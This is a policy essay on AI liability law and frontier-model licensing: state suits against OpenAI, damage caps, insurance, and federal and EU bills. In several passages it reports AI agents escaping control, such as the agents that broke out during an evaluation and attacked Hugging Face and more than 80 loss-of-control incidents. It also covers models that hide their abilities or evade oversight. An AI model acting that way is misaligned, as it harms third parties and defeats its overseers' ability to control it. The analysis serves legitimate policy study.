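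According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but the broader idea of sharing AI profits had supporters within the industry. Altman has told Sanders that he agrees in principle with some public ownership, though not 50%. If supporters won a narrow Senate majority, they could try to pass the tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. However, senators can object to parts of a reconciliation bill whose budget effects are merely incidental, and the commission's voting powers and the protections for its directors could be vulnerable to such objections. Congress might then pass the dividends without the voting powers, which would give Americans a financial interest in faster AI without a new way to slow it down.

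## Does making developers liable for harm also deter catastrophe?

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can restrain a company even when the public owns no part of it and so cannot restrain it through public directors. Anyone a company injures can sue it, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Families and state attorneys general are already suing AI companies over harm to users. In November 2026, California used the same kinds of law against OpenAI after the company lost control of its models during testing.

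### Four kinds of liability

A company is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. The legal publication Lawfare describes a general duty not to carelessly injure people or damage their property, with narrower duties to avoid emotional and reputational harm. Suppose a developer tests a hacking model on a computer it knows is connected to the internet, and the model wipes a hospital's records. The hospital could win a negligence suit by showing that a careful developer would have cut the connection.

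Product liability depends on the condition of the product. A companion chatbot might be defective if it encouraged a teenager's suicidal thoughts when its maker could have designed it to suggest getting help instead. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. If courts agreed, and a model escaped during testing and shut down a power grid, its developer would owe damages even if it had taken every known precaution. But Ryan Calo, another law professor, thinks courts are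 unlikely to apply strict liability to AI under current law if they see the technology as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

A legislature can also write a duty of care into statute and choose whom the duty protects. Axios describes a Senate bill that would require online platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' engagement. A chatbot company might then have to justify a feature that urges teenagers to keep talking. Stone (2026) reports in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* that Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a broader duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another Senate draft that combines a duty of care with preemption of state AI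 laws.

### From chatbots to runaway agents

Many of the suits against OpenAI are about how ChatGPT talks to people. After the Raines sued over their son's death, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, spoke with Sam Altman and was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported. By October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

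On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable and blames the harm to users on OpenAI's drive to "win the AI arms race".

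On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

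Some of these states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The same suit could therefore benefit both a parent and a researcher who worries about automated AI research. But evidence that a chatbot harmed teenagers does not show that self-improving models are dangerous, so a judge could order better protection for children without restricting AI research. The states could also drop the research demand in a settlement. Newsroom America notes that a similar legal strategy won $942 million from Meta. That is less than 0.2% of the value of a $500 billion company.

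California's suit is about frontier safety. Bonta filed it on November 16 over a July attack by about 700 of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes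 after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The claim that OpenAI misled the public may lead developers' lawyers to advise them to make fewer safety promises, since a company can't break promises it hasn't made. The nuisance claim is more useful against catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs usually can't sue for damages until an injury has occurred, but a judge who finds a public nuisance can order a company to end a dangerous practice before it kills anyone.

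The penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of about 53 undisclosed incidents as a violation, the total would be $265,000. If it counted one violation for each person misled, and OpenAI had misled a million people, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

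### Where the incentive stops growing

Suppose a company cares only about what an accident would cost it. It can't pay more than it owns, so its expected cost is:

expected cost = p × min(H, A)

p is the yearly chance of an accident, H is the harm, A is the value of the company's assets, and "min" means the smaller of the two. The table assumes a developer worth $500 billion with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year.

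| Harm | Expected harm per year | Most the company could pay | Expected cost to the company per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10,000 | $10 million | $10,000 |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 billion | $500 million |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $500 billion | $500 million |

The company's incentive to prevent harm grows with the size of the harm, but stops growing at $500 billion. Preventing the $100 trillion accident would be worth up to $100 billion a year to society, but the company would spend only $500 million a year on it. The company would also gain nothing from reducing the harm from $100 trillion to $1 trillion, because either would bankrupt it.

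Liability still gives the company a reason to prevent a catastrophe, because making an accident less likely saves it money. The company would spend up to $500 million a year, while Congress set aside at most $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in fiscal year 2026. But the formula assumes that victims always sue and win. If they had a 50% chance of winning, the company would spend at most $250 million a year.

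Economists call a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds several other reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. Developers are racing for market share, and a company that expects to fail unless it releases a model first has less to lose from an accident. Founders may also be overconfident, and a company may expect the government to rescue it.

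### Charging for near misses

One fix is to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. The Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of a victim's compensation to punish and deter wrongdoing.

In the $100 trillion example, the company expects to bear $500 million of the $100 billion in expected yearly harm, leaving $99.5 billion that it doesn't expect to bear. The same carelessness might also cause an average of ten near misses a year, each doing $10 million of damage. Courts would then have to add $9.95 billion to the award for each near miss to give the company the full incentive. The company could pay one such award, but ten a year would bankrupt it in about five years unless it became safer.

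That award would be 995 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the damage would be $90 million per near miss, or $900 million a year, less than 1% of what the example requires. Judges would also have to estimate how many near misses occur for each catastrophe, and nobody has the data.

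Large awards would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. If California's allegation is true, OpenAI was already keeping most of its incidents from the public when the penalties were much smaller. And some catastrophes may happen without an earlier warning that leads to a lawsuit. For example, a thief could copy a model's weights and use them to design a virus without first causing a $10 million accident.

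### Compulsory insurance and a government backstop

A government could require developers to buy liability insurance, so that victims could collect more than the developer owns. An insurer also has reason to monitor a developer's safety. It can audit the developer, charge less for better precautions, make the developer pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure it. But insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that a developer may take less care once someone else pays for its accidents.

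Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asks when insurers' inspections reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged only superficial compliance. Trout concludes that insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that injure people other than the insured company's customers. Those people can't put pressure on the company by refusing to buy its product, as customers can when a product keeps injuring its users.

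The insurance requirement Trout prefers would apply to a few major developers and cover only catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The coverage would come from a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Members of a mutual would help pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the requirement by buying insurance from its own subsidiary, since the same group of companies would still bear the loss.

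With $1 trillion of coverage, a fair premium for the 1 in 1,000 risk would be $1 billion a year. That is twice what the uninsured company expected to lose, but only 1% of the expected harm from a $100 trillion accident. The premium also makes the company safer only if insurers lower it when the company takes more care, and they have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base the discount.

This kind of insurance would not address the popular grievances. Trout deliberately leaves out routine claims, so the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot would get nothing from the fund. Trout considers a broad insurance requirement worse because, although it would pay more families, thousands of small claims could take up the time of inspectors meant to look for signs of a catastrophe.

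The government could cover losses above the insurer's limit. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Ha-Chi Tran (2026) notes that states sometimes do this for nuclear accidents, but asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that may not provide a comparable public benefit. In the example, the government would cover up to $99 trillion, more than fifteen years of federal revenue, so even the government might be unable to pay.

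Providing this government backstop for free would not make developers more careful, and could make them less careful if they expected it to rescue the company as well as the victims. In the example, a fair fee would be $99 billion a year. Such a fee would amount to the corrective tax discussed earlier and be just as hard to set.

### Harm without a wrong

Liability can't address most job losses. If an insurer lawfully replaces its claims handlers with a model, the handlers lose their income because the model works, not because it is defective. Better testing wouldn't save their jobs, and a more reliable model might eliminate more jobs. The general duty of care covers injuries and property damage, and employers and their suppliers don't usually have a duty to protect workers from competition.

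Some proposals would extend liability to financial losses, but not to those from losing a job to AI. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts compensate people for economic harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Under this rule, a claims handler could sue if an AI agent tricked her into handing over her savings, but not if she lost her job to it.

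Raising electricity bills is also mostly lawful. A household can't sue a data center for buying power, even if doing so raises the regional price. The people in Newton County whose wells ran dry might have a claim if construction caused the damage, but they would have the same claim against the builder of a warehouse. Lawsuits over health insurers' use of AI are more promising. Axios reports that patients have sued insurers for using AI to deny care that doctors had recommended, and these patients can argue that the denials themselves were wrong.

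### Proving who caused the harm

In a chatbot case, the family may have every message, but still has to prove that the messages contributed to the death. A judge or jury has to consider the person's illness, other relationships and earlier attempts. Catastrophic misuse can be harder to trace to a model. Suppose terrorists have a 4% chance of making a virus with textbooks alone and a 6% chance with a model's help. If they use the model and succeed, there is a one in three chance that it made the difference. A court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused the attack would reject the claim, even though the model made an attack 50% more likely.

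Fault can be easier to prove in accidents where a model acts on its own. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the car's software. Ramakrishnan would let a jury decide a negligence case without further evidence of carelessness if a model's behavior closely resembled a crime or clearly broke legitimate expectations of safety. An agent that hacked a bank while its developer was testing it could meet that standard.

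Several companies may also share responsibility for one system. For example, a business may build an agent on an open-weight model and run it on a cloud company's computers for a customer who gives the agent a task. Lior thinks that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models should also pay when their choices contribute to the harm.

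Holding a developer liable is harder when someone else has modified the model. If a criminal fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its refusals, the developer can argue that the criminal made a different product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a product liability bill that would keep the original developer responsible unless someone altered the model "substantially and unforeseeably". People routinely remove refusals from open models, so a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable.

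Full liability for open-weight models would give developers a strong reason not to publish weights, since they can't monitor or recall the copies. Withholding weights could keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it would also leave small businesses more dependent on a few large companies, a popular complaint about AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* would at least protect people who use an open-source system without substantially changing it, by not treating them as developers.

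### Which proposals cover both?

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Developers would be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. The act covers physical injury, property damage, financial loss and emotional distress caused by AI systems of any size.

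The act would make it easier for families to hold companies liable. Companies could not use their terms of service to take away users' right to sue. Courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to a child, so a company could not easily excuse a missing warning. A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident.

The act would also cover victims of a disaster caused by a released model. A developer would escape strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, which excludes changes the developer reasonably anticipated. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a business that deployed the model could owe the damages instead. This would discourage a bank from using a model whose developer could not pay for an accident. But the bank's assets are limited too, so victims of a large enough catastrophe still could not collect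 all they were owed.

The act offers the least protection against harm from models that have not been released. Its test for defects applies "at the time of sale or distribution", but a model could escape from a developer's laboratory without ever being sold or distributed. Victims would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the act leaves states free to pass stronger protections, so a state could fill this gap. If Congress does not pass the act before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

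The draft SAFE AI Act is much better suited to accidents before release. It would let the government test and block models, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company hacked by a developer's escaped agents could use that rule. A teenager harmed in conversation with a chatbot probably could not, because a user is not a third party. The rule also would not clearly cover harm by a criminal who got exactly the help he asked for. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and two Democratic ones. It would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), so it need not stop states from suing over chatbots.

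Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also help people outside the transaction by making it easier for them to sue developers over harm by AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). On the day Trahan released it, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

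The EU has already passed a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive makes it easier for people to claim compensation for defective commercial AI because they don't have to prove carelessness, and in some difficult cases courts can presume a defect or a causal link. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, so it could help both a chatbot user's family and the victims of a much larger accident.

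However, the directive compensates people but not companies, and it doesn't cover models that developers are still testing in-house. The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after AI agents caused harm during testing.

| Proposal or law | Chatbot harms a teenager | Released model causes a disaster | Model escapes during testing |
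|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Covered if the product was defective or the developer careless | Covered on the same terms | Probably not covered |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably not covered | Covered if the model acted on its own against third parties | Covered |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covered if the product was defective | Covered for people, not companies | Not covered |

The AI LEAD Act and the EU directive therefore cover both ordinary and catastrophic harm, but only once a model has been released. None of the three makes a developer pay more than its assets are worth.

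The Future of Life Institute has dealt with the two kinds of harm separately, publishing a product liability bill and the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary, the act would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its customers and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. But the act's findings state that the harm could be too large for victims or customers to absorb or insure, and a developer might be unable to pay for it either.

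Critics object that strict liability would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But developers would pay for all of that harm while keeping only part of the value their models create. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer keeps $2 billion, and is likely to cause $3 billion in harm. Society would gain $7 billion, but the developer would lose $1 billion and so would cancel the model. The objection is much weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because the developer would then pay for only a fraction of the harm.

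Some proposals would reduce liability instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity from suits in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. For example, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish information about how their models work.

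Giving developers immunity in exchange for technical disclosure is a bad deal for people with ordinary injuries. Liability works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for, and an injured patient would lose the right to sue and get a technical document in return. The exchange makes more sense for catastrophic risk, where the threat of a lawsuit is already too weak and early information might save lives, but patients would still lose their claims so that others could have that information. An alternative that takes less from victims would let them sue but stop them from using a company's own incident report as evidence against it if the company filed the report promptly.

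## Would licensing the largest models answer any popular grievance?

A developer that must pay damages for harm can still decide when a model is safe enough to release, but a licensing law would require it to get the government's permission first. OpenAI once openly advocated licenses for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of AI regulation by the think tank CSIS. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted several bills that would create a licensing system or something close to one. They wrote these bills mainly to prevent catastrophes, so any help for displaced workers or worried parents would mostly be a side effect.

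### From threshold to shutdown

A licensing law first has to define which models need a license. A compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, is easy to apply before training starts, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A revenue threshold misses a company that sells nothing, though a spending threshold can catch that company if it is well funded. A capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a virus, targets the danger directly, but nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until someone has trained and tested the model. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act combined thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

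A developer above the threshold applies for a license by describing its model, how it will protect the weights and what it will do if the model misbehaves. Testers then try to get the model to help with a weapon, break into a protected computer or hide its abilities.

These tests will make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. They would catch 18 dangerous models, miss two, and wrongly flag 49 safe ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged models would be dangerous. More testing would correct some of the errors, but nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out.

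The decision also depends on what happens if the agency does nothing. A slow or understaffed agency holds up every model if developers need its approval, but lets models through if developers can go ahead unless it objects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

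The agency can attach conditions to an approval, such as limits on who may use the model or a duty to report attempts to misuse it. It also needs a way to halt a model that turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in tests. A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran covers only shutdowns. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company can halt a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't stop people from running weights they have already downloaded.

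### Approval before training, internal use or release

Before training, a regulator can examine only a plan. It can check that the data center is secure enough to protect the weights, that the developer will test the model in an isolated environment, and that the planned increase in compute is not too large. These checks help prevent theft and development that moves faster than safety work. The regulator can't determine whether the model will be able to give instructions for making a virus, because the model doesn't exist yet.

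Testers can examine the finished model before the developer uses it internally, while few people have access to it. This is the best time to catch a model that might evade its developer's control, and to decide whether the developer may use it to automate research on its successor. A developer that needed approval only before release could use a dangerous model internally for months.

Approval before release comes too late to prevent those dangers, but early enough to prevent misuse by customers. It is also the last chance to keep dangerous weights off the internet.

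Two of these checkpoints would have come too late for the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation, and developers normally evaluate a model before asking for permission to use or sell it. Only rules about the test environment, set before or during training, could have applied in time.

### What the bills would require

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private "independent verification organizations" would test the models. Schiff had earlier called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). But a requirement that applies only at release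 would not stop a developer from using an unapproved model to automate its research.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, fills that gap. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, and the first to deal directly with the pace of development. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit development inputs such as compute. The Center could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

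Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If capabilities kept doubling every four months, as in the studies McGuire cites, they would grow about 23-fold during those 18 months. The Secretary would therefore have to rely mostly on emergency orders at first, without the standards and routine tests that are supposed to guide them.

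Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its predecessor let developers decide whether to release even models that posed a serious threat, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained. The new version lets the government block dangerous models, but without standards, developers can't know in advance which test results would lead to a block.

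Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a narrower measure in September 2025. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create an Energy Department program to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To deploy such a model, a developer would have to take part in the program and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. But the bill doesn't require the model to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated fully could release it even after receiving an alarming report.

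The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights. In-house use needs no clearance, although the department could demand information as soon as a company took steps to start a training run. The minimum fine for violations would be $1 million a day, which over a full year is less than 2% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, which could include nationalization.

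The bill does list damage to labor markets among the harms to assess. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", though a court might read the "and" as requiring damage to all three. The department would also have to evaluate for Congress whether the tested models could threaten economic competition, including in labor markets.

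Sanders and Casar's September bill would go much further. It would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

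The bill would also ban models with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. If McGuire is right that current models can guide an untrained person through engineering a virus, the ban could cover products that millions of people already use, though Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. A ban that broad would slow both dangerous development and the automation of people's work, but it would also take useful tools away from those people.

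| Proposal | Who tests the model | When the developer needs clearance | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Before release | Commerce Department regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Before internal use and before release | Commerce Secretary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | No binding safety standard to meet | Commerce Department regulator |
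| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Before release, by taking part in testing | Nobody, if the developer cooperates |
| Sanders and Casar bill | New AI department | Before development and before release | New AI department |

### Licensing without a licensing law

The Trump administration already decides when some models may go on sale. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department also used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their advanced hacking abilities, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates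 the shutdown to June 12 and the models' return to July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. But the White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

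The informal system can act quickly, which matters when a new model can break into hospital computer systems. But Congress wrote export law to control which technology reaches foreigners, and that law has no test for whether a model is safe to sell to an American company. The public also can't see what the government tests for. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not release details of the framework. A parent or worker therefore has no say in what the review covers, and a developer can't tell whether the government treated a competitor the same way.

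Anthropic responded with a draft bill, which it circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standards. Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

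The example of 1,000 models shows why the burden of proof matters so much. If a court blocked only models that were more likely than not to be dangerous, it would block none of the 67 flagged models on test results alone, because only about a quarter of them are dangerous. All 18 dangerous models in that group would go on sale. If developers had to show that their models were safe, the agency could hold back all 67, which would delay 49 safe ones. When one mistake could kill thousands of people, delaying safe models is usually less harmful than releasing dangerous ones.

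The draft would also require the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that it doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. Hashim does praise the draft's rules on company security, and considers its provisions on containment failures and automated research better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language that overrides state laws and suggested later proposals would address some of the other problems.

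### What would a worker, parent or ratepayer gain?

A license does little for a worker whose job a safe model can do. If a regulator takes a month to approve a model that processes insurance claims, the claims handlers keep their jobs for an extra month. After that, the insurer may adopt the model faster than it would have without a license, because government approval reassures its managers and lawyers.

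The SAFE AI Act's limits on pace could give workers more time. Suppose capabilities double every four months and the developer trains its next model during each one-month review. Every model reaches customers a month late, so an eightfold improvement takes 13 months instead of 12. If the regulator instead allowed only one doubling every eight months, the same improvement would take 24 months. Workers would have longer to retrain and safety researchers would have longer to study each model, a combination few measures in this field offer.

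The limit would not protect workers from models that already exist, or from narrower systems below the threshold, such as those that drive trucks.

Parents would gain less from licensing, because a test for biological weapons risk doesn't check how a chatbot talks to a teenager in distress, and a companion app may run on a model too small to need a license.

Ratepayers would gain almost nothing from a rule requiring approval before a model's release, because the data center would already have used the electricity to train it. A limit on training compute might reduce demand for electricity, but the developer could use the same chips to serve customers, in which case the power bill would hardly change.

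Licensing more directly addresses the complaint that a few executives decide everything. It gives an official the power to overrule them, and many people want that. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Licensing does not spread wealth, though, and whether it spreads power depends on how well courts and Congress can check that official.

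### Adding a popular benefit

License fees could finance a fund for displaced workers. Providing one public job for each AI-attributed layoff announced through November would cost $14 billion a year. If five developers split that equally, each would owe $2.8 billion a year. That is far more than it costs to review a model, so the fee would really be a tax.

A fee on each approval would also bias the agency toward approving models. At $500 million per approved model, the fund would lose enough for 5,000 jobs at $100,000 each every time the agency refused one. A fixed annual fee, like the one suggested earlier to pay for inspectors, would avoid this. But if the agency permanently revoked one developer's license, the fund would still lose $2.8 billion, enough for 28,000 jobs. A smaller fee that paid only for testing would strengthen the license, and Congress could fund help for workers through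 an ordinary tax.

Child-safety conditions would do more for the families they reach. A frontier developer could lose its license if its chatbot lacked parental controls or encouraged self-harm, which is a much stronger threat than a fine of a few thousand dollars. Parents would also have a reason to defend the licensing agency when companies tried to weaken it.

A child-safety condition would be hard to enforce through a model license because it applies to a product rather than the model itself. Each week, a company may change how its chatbot talks to teenagers without retraining the model, and the agency would have to review each change or let the condition lapse. If five developers each released four models a year and each review took ten specialists one month, the agency would need about 17 specialists. If child-safety checks doubled the work, it would need about 33, or the reviews would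 take twice as long.

The condition also makes political refusals more likely, because officials would have to judge what a chatbot says. An administration that disliked a model's answers about religion or sex could call them unsafe for children and withhold the license. A separate agency with power over products for minors would avoid much of this, because it could stop a company from offering the chatbot to teenagers while hospitals and businesses kept using the underlying model. Schiff has separated the two subjects in this way. His chatbot bill with Senator John Curtis would require design safeguards and parental settings, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026).

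A required assessment of job effects fits better with the tests that a safety regulator already needs. Testers might check whether a model can automate AI research by giving it programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or a week. The results would also give some indication of which programmers the model could replace. With extra tests in accounting or claims handling, the agency could publish an early warning for unions, colleges and state unemployment offices.

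The assessment should not decide whether the developer gets a license. A regulator can prohibit models that help a novice make a virus, but it has no comparable way to decide how many lost jobs are too many. A model that threatened 100,000 jobs might also make medical care cheaper for millions of people. Before an election, a president could deny a license because of predicted layoffs in a contested state, or approve a supporter's model based on a more optimistic forecast. Job-loss forecasts are also much less reliable than tests of what a model can do today.

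Hawley and Blumenthal avoid that problem because no assessment under their bill can block a release. But the bill calls for classified testing and sends the formal test report to the participating companies. Congress would get a yearly plan that summarizes the results. A claims handler deciding whether to retrain might never see the relevant findings, so the bill would need to require publication of the findings on jobs.

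### Small firms, open weights and political favors

The objection that licenses protect incumbents has some merit. If a license costs $50 million in staff time and testing, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 50% for one with $100 million. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July FRONTIER Act with Trahan, answers that tying the rules to large research spending leaves smaller firms free to build. That protects most startups, but a company trying to become the sixth frontier developer would still face the full cost just as it began to compete. Government-funded testing would reduce that cost, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks testing by the government could also be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs.

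Supporters of private verifiers reply that a market for testing would attract money and talent to a field that now depends on a few small organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that market to take years to develop. Government testers are the safer choice for at least the next few models, provided Congress pays for them.

Some companies also fear for their trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, made this objection to audits and data-sharing in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. There is also a safety risk: if the Energy Department collected copies of every frontier model's weights, a thief would have another place to steal them. Evaluators who work inside the company, as under the SAFE AI Act, can test a model without creating that copy.

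Open-weight models are harder to license because nobody can suspend or monitor published copies. A regulator would have to judge an open release more strictly than an online service, so some useful models would stay closed, with the same harm to small businesses as under full liability. A capability threshold would limit that harm because developers could still publish most open models without a license. But it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a dangerous one.

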